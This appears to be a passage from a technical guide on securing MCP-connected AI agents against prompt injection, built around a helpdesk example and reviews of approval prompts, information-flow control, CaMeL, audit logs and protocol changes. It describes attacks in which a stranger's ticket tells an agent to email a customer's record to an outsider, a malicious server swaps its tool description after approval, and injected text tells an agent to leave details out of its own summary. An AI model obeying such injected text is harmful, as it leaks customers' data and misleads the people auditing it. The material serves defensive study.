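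Asking users to set rules in advance may not help either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the participants had asked for. Some participants approved each action, while others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

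Participants with rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, by 20.1 percentage points. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved many of the actions they were asked about. No attacker was involved, but the same habit would help an attacker. The helpdesk company should itself set the "never" rule for clear dangers, such as emailing a customer's record to a stranger.

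"Always allow" buttons often cover every use of a tool, so an employee who clicks one to email a brochure also approves future emails to any recipient with any attachment. ConLeash, built by Li, Khabra and colleagues (*Options, Not Clicks*, 2026), offers narrower permissions for particular files and recipients and asks again when a call goes beyond them. In 984 test traces, it let through 98.3% of harmless calls without asking the user and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the permission. It caught 95.5% in 50 real agent sessions.

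### What should an approval request show?

A request can look harmless on its own because the danger comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a normal approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

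The researchers tested four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
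| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. It is unclear whether organizing that information around the consequence also helped, because the adjusted difference from the full log could be anywhere from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the user's original limits, showing the exact action, stating its combined effect and linking that statement to the evidence. A helpdesk prompt could read: "This email contains details from Maria's record and would go to an address that is not on her file. The address came from a ticket by an unknown sender." The prompt should also warn that the email can't be unsent, because *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action is reversible.

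Even the best approval prompt in this study let through about a quarter of unsafe actions, and it took twice as long as the simplest one. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show only a one-line raw command. The helpdesk should therefore ask for approval rarely, and when it does, it should give the employee enough information to decide.

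### Information-flow control, step by step

Information-flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity, and blocks actions that would send the data anywhere its label forbids. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for agents, developed at Microsoft. It works in three steps, shown here with a stranger's ticket about an order belonging to a customer called Maria.

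Each item gets two **data labels**, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. Maria's order history is trusted, and she and support staff may read it. The ticket is untrusted, and the stranger and support staff may read it.

**Carry the labels along.** Anything made from several items is untrusted if any one of them is. Its permitted readers are only those who may read every item. A draft reply that uses both the order history and the ticket therefore has these readers:

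{staff, Maria} ∩ {staff, stranger} = {staff}

**A check before a tool runs** can allow a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another check can allow data to leave only if every recipient may read it. The draft can't go to the stranger. If Maria had sent the ticket herself, she would be allowed to read both items, so the second check would let the draft go to her.

An ordinary program makes these checks, so persuasive wording has no effect on them. But once the ticket enters the model's context, everything the model writes afterward becomes untrusted, and the first rule blocks any consequential action.

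Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by storing the ticket in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a separate model without tools answer a question about its contents. An answer limited to yes or no can't contain an instruction, so the operator's rules can allow the main model to see it.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without any checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With checks, none succeeded against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successes, but the researchers rejected them after examining them by hand. The checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed:

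| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks failed because they told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. An attacker wants the agent to do the same thing, and the checks can't distinguish a helpful file from a hostile one.

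The security result also depends on correct labels. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. FIDES doesn't guarantee correct answers either. For example, a hostile email could still make the separate model write an empty summary.

### Gaps in the labels, and fewer approvals

A label protects data only while it stays attached to that data. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes a system that checked labels when data passed through one transfer function. An agent that had already read the data could put it into an ordinary tool call without its label. The researchers closed this route by giving the agent a reference to sensitive data instead of the text, but that works only if the agent can't get the text some other way.

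An agent has to send out some labelled data, such as a delivery address that a courier needs. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a rule can release data only if the task requires it and the recipient is authorized. A model's explanation can't remove a label, so an agent can't get around the rule by arguing for a release.

Labels can also reduce the number of approvals, because the host needs approval only for actions that fail the check. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES to include the rules in the agent's planning. With the model o4-mini, the resulting agent, PRUDENTIA, needed 19.2 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of tasks, slightly fewer than FIDES's 75.7%.

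PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of giving ten separate approvals. But if the user overlooks an injected instruction in the email, the agent will treat that instruction as trusted.

### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before any model reads untrusted data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its main parts:

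- A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts information from it, but has no tools.
- An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the operator's rules before each tool call.

A ticket can change a value, such as an order number, but can't add a new step to the program. The rules on sources and readers are still needed because a false value could send a legitimate email to the wrong person.

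CaMeL's original design covers one agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) shows how the protection can fail when agents hand work to each other. Suppose the helpdesk's main agent includes text from a stranger's ticket in its instructions to an email agent. The email agent takes those instructions as its user's request, so its planner treats the stranger's words as trusted. The paper's solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps tool results out of the instructions.

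They tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, average of five models | Tasks completed by GPT-5.5 | Tasks completed by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 86.6% | 78.4% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 73.2% | 38.1% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 66.0% | 24.7% |

No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so in this test the company would have lost about a fifth of its tasks for no measured gain in security. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers have had some success against every leading model in a large public competition. The researchers also ran CaMeL without rules on where data may go, so the test measured only how well it protects the plan.

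Another test found that CaMeL interfered much more with ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the paper's own system, completed 59. The researchers had adapted CaMeL's code to their test, and their set-up differed from Peters-Gill and colleagues', so a company should measure the effect on its own tasks.

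Most of the failed tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests failed because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing the data. If an employee types "do whatever this ticket asks", the planner can't know which steps to include. Planning ahead is even harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that such plans contained 41.1 tool calls on average, compared with 4.9 for AgentDojo.

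Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which adds a check of the whole program before it runs. It maps the program's possible paths and tests them against rules such as "no refund before approval". If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the planner, which can then repair the program. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached the refund, after other steps had already run.

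CaMeL can still reveal small amounts of information through the choice of which steps to run. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL's tracking can miss a value's dependence on untrusted data when the program skips a step. This matters less than sending out a whole record, but it means CaMeL's current software doesn't enforce its rules perfectly.

### Applying the limits to the helpdesk

The helpdesk can combine several of these limits and doesn't need a full version of CaMeL. The outgoing tool here is email:

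| Resource | Who can write it | Sensitivity | May share a session with email? | Control chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | Managers | Low: all staff may read it | Yes | The host loads only the version that managers approved |
| Customer record | Staff, and customers who edit their own profile | High | Yes, but email can go only to that customer's verified address | Access covers only the open case. The server leaves out internal fraud notes and customers' free text |
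| Incoming ticket | Anyone who can write to the support address | Often high, because customers include personal details | No | A model without tools extracts an order number and a reason from a fixed list |
| Database schema | Engineers | Moderate: it could help an attacker plan | No | The host doesn't load it, because the assistant searches orders through fixed queries |

An employee also approves each refund, because a correct recipient doesn't mean that the customer is owed money.

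Now suppose a stranger sends a ticket about Maria's order, 4471. The ticket contains an ordinary complaint and an instruction to email the customer's details to an outside address. An employee asks the assistant to prepare a refund.

1. The host labels the ticket untrusted and keeps it out of the main session.
2. The model without tools returns "4471" and "damaged item". The instruction fits in neither field, so the main model never receives it.
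3. The server lets the assistant read Maria's record but no other customer's.
4. The assistant drafts a reply for the employee. The email tool will accept only Maria's verified address.

In this case, keeping the ticket in a separate session stops the attack. But suppose the employee finds the extracted fields too brief and pastes the whole ticket into the main session. The main model then reads the injected instruction and tries to email Maria's details to the stranger. The email tool blocks the message because the address isn't Maria's.

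Labels could stop it too, depending on the rules. The host would probably treat the pasted text as trusted because it came from the employee. The rule about trusted decisions would then allow the email, but the rule about permitted readers would block it because the stranger isn't permitted to read Maria's record. Kolluri and colleagues let data leave if either rule allows it, reasoning that a decision made without untrusted data is probably deliberate. The helpdesk should let data leave only if both rules allow it.

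The same restriction also blocks legitimate replies. If Maria has lost access to her old email account and writes from a new one, the assistant can't reply to her there. The software can't distinguish her request from the stranger's, so an employee has to confirm her identity and send the reply. Employees also have to read any ticket that doesn't fit the fixed fields, such as a request to refund one item and exchange another.

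The stranger could still cause an unnecessary refund if the employee approves it without checking. The money should go back to Maria's original payment method, so the stranger wouldn't receive it, but the company would still lose it.

### Reconstructing what happened

If a leak does occur, the company needs to know which resources the assistant read before it acted. A useful audit record includes the time, the case, the employee, the exact resource and its version, the details of each tool call and the result of each check. It also links each action to the data it used. For the pasted ticket, the record might look like this:

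| Time | Event | Data used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Host reads ticket 882 | None | Labelled untrusted |
| 10:01 | Assistant reads Maria's record | Order number from ticket 882 | Allowed |
| 10:03 | Employee pastes text into the main session | Matches ticket 882 | Recorded as the employee's message |
| 10:04 | Assistant tries to email an outside address | Maria's record and the pasted text | Blocked |

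The team can then search for other cases that used ticket 882 or for other emails to the same address. The links between the ticket and the email narrow the search, but the order of events doesn't prove that the ticket caused the email.

The host or a gateway should write this record itself. In the Jira demonstration, the injected text instructed the agent to omit the details from its summary, so the agent's own account would have misled an investigator. Hossain and colleagues use a separate monitor that records the actual calls and their effects. When the agent makes a file from several sources, the monitor links the file to all of them, even if it can't determine which ones the agent copied from. In a test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of attacks that caused harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

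The database log isn't enough, because it may show only that the MCP server requested Maria's record. The host can give each request a reference number and have the server pass it to the database, so the team can match the two logs.

Detailed records create privacy risks. If they include full tickets and customer records, they become a second copy of the customer database that more people may be able to read. They also closely track employees' work, including every request an employee approves. Errico and colleagues list privacy-preserving agent operation as an open research problem.

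The company can reduce the cost by storing each resource's address, its labels and a hash of its contents instead of the text. It can use the hash to confirm that a saved ticket is the one the assistant read, but not to restore a deleted ticket. The company could keep the full text for a few weeks in a store that only investigators can open, and keep the references for longer. If it discovers an attack after the text has been deleted, it may still be able to identify which ticket came first, but not what instructions that ticket contained.

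## What does the protocol guarantee, and who must supply the rest?

If a stranger's ticket gets Maria's record out of the helpdesk, the company could blame the protocol, the host, the model or its own settings. Specialists also disagree about where the fault lies. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, Willison (2025) argues that the flaws are "not inherent to the MCP protocol itself", because they appear whenever a model with tools reads untrusted text. Maloyan and Namiot call the weaknesses architectural and argue that repairing individual servers won't remove them.

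MCP's maintainers take a middle position. In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, they wrote that MCP adds "the ease of assembling the chain", since users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That seems right, because an assistant with a built-in inbox and email tool would be just as exposed without MCP, but MCP lets many more people build such an assistant by accident. The harder disagreement is over which safeguards the protocol should require and which it should leave to each product.

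That disagreement came up in 2026 over local servers, which a host starts as programs on its own machine. The security company OX Security found that unsanitized user input could reach the command that starts a server. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic declined to patch the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* follows similar reasoning: a malicious local server can already run any code, because someone chose to run it, so whoever deploys it has to isolate it. This answer is fair when a developer picks the program, but weaker when a website lets visitors fill in part of the command, because those visitors never had permission to run programs there.

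### Principles the protocol can't enforce

The overview in the November 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* sets out principles on consent, privacy and tool safety, but acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A protocol can define the form of a message, and a program can reject one that breaks the rules. But the helpdesk's server can't detect what the host does with Maria's record after receiving it, or whether an employee understood a consent screen.

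One of the specification's principles is that hosts must not send resource data elsewhere without the user's consent. This principle isn't binding, because the specification gives "must" binding force only in capitals, and here it is in lower case. The wording that follows is capitalized, but it is only a recommendation that developers SHOULD build consent flows and access controls. A host that sent customer records to an analytics company without asking the user would violate the principle but could still claim to conform to the specification.

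Developers don't always follow the binding rules either. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) compared ten MCP development kits with the specification and found 1,265 potential risks from rules the kits did not follow. The researchers reported a random sample of 26 to maintainers, who acknowledged 20, and five received high priority. Most of the 1,265 remain unconfirmed, but the sample suggests many are real faults.

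### What the security guidance covers

The Model Context Protocol project's *Security Best Practices* is mostly about logins, tokens and network addresses. Its firmest rules include these:

- A server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. Otherwise, a token for the company calendar might open customer records.
- A server that connects users to another company's service through one shared identity must get the user's consent separately for each client.
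- A host that installs local servers with one click must show the full command and get the user's approval before running it.

The guidance also recommends that the client start with a few low-risk scopes and ask for more when a task needs them. A scope is a named permission attached to a token, such as permission to read tickets. But if the server's first login request names no scope, the client requests every scope that the server lists. A helpdesk server that lists "export all customers" could then give that permission to an assistant that only needs to read tickets. To avoid this, the server's developer should name the scope each operation needs and keep rarely used scopes off the general list.

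The page has no section on instructions in retrieved content. A developer could follow all of it and still build an assistant that obeys instructions in a stranger's ticket. The specification relies heavily on people to stop unwanted tool calls. It recommends confirmation prompts and a human who can refuse. Willison suggests treating those recommendations as requirements. Hosts should do so, though Hossain and colleagues' experiment shows that approval can't be the only protection.

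### The authorization changes of July 2026

The July revision made it harder to misdirect a login. When an employee connects the assistant to a server that uses OAuth, the client sends the employee to an authorization server, which checks the employee's identity and returns a short-lived code. The client then exchanges the code for an access token. A client may deal with many authorization servers, and in a mix-up attack, a malicious one tries to get the client to hand over a code that an honest one issued.

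Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds a check against it:

1. The client records which authorization server it is about to use.
2. The authorization server returns its own identifier, called `iss` (issuer), with the code.
3. The client compares the identifier with its record before it exchanges the code. If they differ, it must not go ahead.

Clients must make this comparison when the identifier is present, but authorization servers only SHOULD send it. If an honest server leaves it out, the check gives no protection.

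Clients must also store their credentials separately for each authorization server and never reuse them with another. The revision deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, which let clients register themselves automatically, and replaces it with a metadata document at a web address that the client's developer controls. The document shows who controls the address, but for an app on someone's own computer, it can't prove which local program is receiving the login code.

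Removing sessions also changed authorization. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, platform teams using the previous revision had no clean way to approve a single call by one agent for one user without reconstructing the session around it. Every request now includes the information a gateway needs to approve or refuse it. The helpdesk's gateway could, for example, stop an agent that handles only parcel tracking from reading any customer record.

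Akamai says the revision eliminates session hijacking at the protocol level, unsolicited prompts from servers and weak authentication methods. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that it also moves critical duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Kale adds that a gateway must now inspect every call, not just the start of a session. For the helpdesk, the revision is a net improvement only if someone writes those checks.

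### A verified sender can still send unsafe content

A typical MCP deployment, as Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out, involves more than a user and an application. Authorization can span several systems and organizations. The July changes help these parties identify one another, but none of the checks concerns what a ticket asks for:

| Check on a stranger's ticket | What it establishes |
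|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | The client has reached the company's ticket server |
| Issuer identifier | The login code came from the expected authorization server |
| Access token | The employee may read the ticket |
| Signature on the original email | The email came from the domain it names |

Even perfect proof of who wrote a text wouldn't establish that the assistant should follow its instructions. Suppose Maria proves that she wrote a ticket asking the assistant to refund all her orders from the past five years. She is entitled to ask, but the company hasn't authorized her to direct its assistant. Permission to write text is separate from permission to give orders, and an access token doesn't affect how the model treats the text.

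Mohiuddin's Internet-Draft notes that servers, in turn, trust tool calls to come from an authorized host with vetted inputs. The refund server treats the employee's valid token as proof that the employee wanted the refund, but the model chose the order and the amount, possibly after reading an injected instruction. So the server needs its own rules, such as refusing to refund more than the customer paid.

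### What the NSA criticized

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation*, published guidance for organizations that use MCP. It concluded that MCP's security depends heavily on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The agency was writing about the November 2025 revision, so the July changes have overtaken part of its criticism:

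| Subject | The NSA's criticism | Position after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | The protocol doesn't tie a session to an identity, and many products omit logins or roles | Sessions are gone and each request stands alone, but a server can still operate without a login |
| Approval | An approved server can often gain new functions or data access without fresh approval | The project's Security Interest Group is discussing the problem |
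| Tokens | The core specification sets no required rules for expiry, renewal or revocation | Credentials are now tied to their issuer, but the listed changes set no token lifetime |
| Logging | The specification gives only basic guidance, and many products record very little | The project has deprecated MCP's own log messages and suggests OpenTelemetry for traces |

The NSA cites a demonstration involving WhatsApp to show how approval can fail. A malicious server displayed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it with a hostile one after the second use. The user had approved both this server and a separate, trusted WhatsApp server, but not the new description, which led the client to expose the user's messages through the WhatsApp server.

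The NSA also criticized the loose handling of structured data, which can let a program treat a comment or prompt as something to execute. It warned about products that interpret the same message differently, and about floods of complex requests that exhaust a server. It was also concerned about reuse. For example, a developer might build a weather server with no restrictions, and a colleague might later use it to process information about people at each location.

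### What the NSA recommended

The NSA advises organizations to go beyond the protocol's own suggestions. Much of its advice is ordinary security practice applied to MCP:

- **Data zones.** Group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. Public tools can share a zone, while tools for health or financial records need separate, controlled access. Prefer a local server for private data.
- **Outgoing traffic.** Send external connections through a filtering proxy or a data-loss prevention system that allows only specific addresses and methods.
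- **Inputs and permissions.** Check each input's format, size and context, and run each tool in a sandbox with only the access it needs.
- **Messages.** Sign sensitive messages, and give them expiry times and protection against replay, in which someone sends an old message again.
- **Records.** Log every tool and model call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result.
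- **Upkeep.** Choose maintained servers, keep an inventory, install fixes, and scan the network for servers that nobody approved.

The NSA also recommends treating every output as untrusted input to the next step, even if it comes from a component the organization has vetted. In the helpdesk, the model without tools might read a ticket and return order number 4471. Before the main session uses that number, an ordinary program should confirm that it has the right format and belongs to the customer whose case is open. The check would catch a wrong order number even if the model had been reliable for months.

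These recommendations vary in strength. Sandboxes and outgoing filters work whether or not the model follows an injected instruction, but scanning outputs for disallowed keywords, as the NSA suggests, would miss an instruction written in ordinary words. The agency also advises caution with security proxies built for MCP because they are still maturing.

### Proposals to change the protocol

Maloyan and Namiot want the protocol to require some of these checks. In the December 2024 version they studied, a server declared its own capabilities and the client had no trusted authority to check them against. A server could also ask the host's model to complete a prompt, a feature called sampling, and present its text in the user's role. The researchers examined Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, and none showed users that such a message came from a server.

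Those products could have added a warning themselves. Maloyan and Namiot reply that the specification's silence let all three leave it out, so the protocol should require one. Their proposed extension, AttestMCP, would work as follows for the helpdesk's ticket server:

1. A certificate authority verifies who runs the server and signs a certificate listing its capabilities, such as resources and tools. Companies like Anthropic and Cursor would run these authorities for their own products.
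2. The server adds an authentication code, a timestamp and a single-use random value to each message. The client rejects altered, old or repeated messages.
3. Any sampling request carries a label naming the server, so the host can distinguish it from the user's own words.
4. The host asks the user before data from the ticket server goes to another server.

The July revision weakens one part of this case by deprecating sampling and allowing servers to ask for a completion only in reply to a client's request. Sampling still works during the deprecation period, though, and the point about self-declared capabilities doesn't depend on sampling.

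*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) assigns 49 attacks to the layers where defences against them belong. The six layers are the model provider, host, client, server, network transport and registry (the catalogue from which people install servers). Each attack has a primary layer, the earliest point with enough information and authority to stop it, and a secondary layer in case that fails. For a server that becomes malicious after approval, for example, the primary layer is the registry and the secondary layer is the host. The registry can check only what the developer submits, while the host can watch what the server does later.

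They also judged which attacks 13 existing products were in a position to stop, without testing the products. They concluded that the products mostly protect tools and leave large gaps in hosts, transport and the supply chain. The percentages behind this conclusion are unreliable. The summary table lists one product, ToolHive, as covering every registry attack, but the detailed table lists it as covering none.

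The assignment of duties is more useful, and the detailed table shows at least one gap. None of the 13 products covers "control-flow hijack", in which planted text redirects an agent's sequence of steps. CaMeL addresses this by fixing the plan before a model reads untrusted data, but it wasn't among the products reviewed.

### What protocol checks cost and leave undone

AttestMCP adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, which is little compared with the half-second to two seconds that a model typically takes to respond. Isolating servers from one another affects users more, because agents complete fewer tasks. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, agents completed 94.2% of tasks with no isolation, 87.4% when the host asked the user about each transfer, and 61.8% when the host blocked all transfers.

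Someone would also have to run the certificate authorities and revoke stolen certificates quickly. Until most servers had certificates, hosts would have to accept unsigned servers or lose access to them. The researchers acknowledge that approval fatigue would weaken the extension.

Certificates don't fix the model's tendency to follow injected instructions, because a genuine server can still deliver instructions written by a third party. With AttestMCP, injected instructions in resources still succeeded 18.4% of the time. Maloyan and Namiot concede that injection through legitimately retrieved content "cannot be solved at the protocol layer".

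MCP's maintainers likewise say that even an honest annotation doesn't make the model resist an instruction. They advise using network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee.

Still, the protocol could carry information that a host needs for its own checks. Information-flow control depends on identifying which text came from outsiders, and often only the server has that information. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI staff had written together. If an annotation marked a ticket as coming from a stranger, the host could restrict the email tool as soon as the assistant had read it. The Model Context Protocol project lists annotations on tool responses as an open question, and the scope of its Security Interest Group includes server identity and attestation.

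The helpdesk company runs its own servers, so if it also controls the host, it can add a private label for outsiders' text and have the host act on it, without waiting for a standard one. The maintainers suggest trying out tool labels this way before proposing them for everyone.

### Who has to do what

MCP governs messages between programs, so it places no duties on model developers. Its strictest rules cover who is connecting and what they may fetch. The host developer and the deploying organization are mostly responsible for handling text from outsiders. The last column covers the specification and the project's official security guidance.

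| Responsible party | Duty | Status in MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Server author | Validate every resource URI | Required |
| Server author | Check the caller's permission for each sensitive resource | Recommended |
| Server author | Reject tokens issued for another service | Required |
| Server author | Include a caching label in each completed resource reply | Required |
| Server author | Refuse to accept a state handle as proof of identity | Required |
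| Server author | Mark text that outsiders wrote | Silent |
| Host developer | Check the issuer before using a login code | Required if the identifier is present |
| Host developer | Keep credentials for each authorization server separate | Required |
| Host developer | Build consent flows for sharing users' data | Recommended |
| Host developer | Let a person refuse any tool call | Recommended |
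| Host developer | Keep retrieved content apart from the user's instructions | Silent |
| Host developer | Limit the assistant's actions after it reads an outsider's text | Silent |
| Model developer | Train the model to resist injected instructions | Silent |
| Model developer | Publish attack success rates for resources and tool results | Silent |
| Deploying organization | Require a login for servers that hold private data | Optional |
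| Deploying organization | Grant only the scopes a task needs | Recommended |
| Deploying organization | Isolate local servers from other files and networks | Recommended |
| Deploying organization | Filter outgoing connections | Recommended for login-related requests |
| Deploying organization | Decide which servers may share a session | Silent |
| Deploying organization | Link each action in the audit record to the data behind it | Silent |
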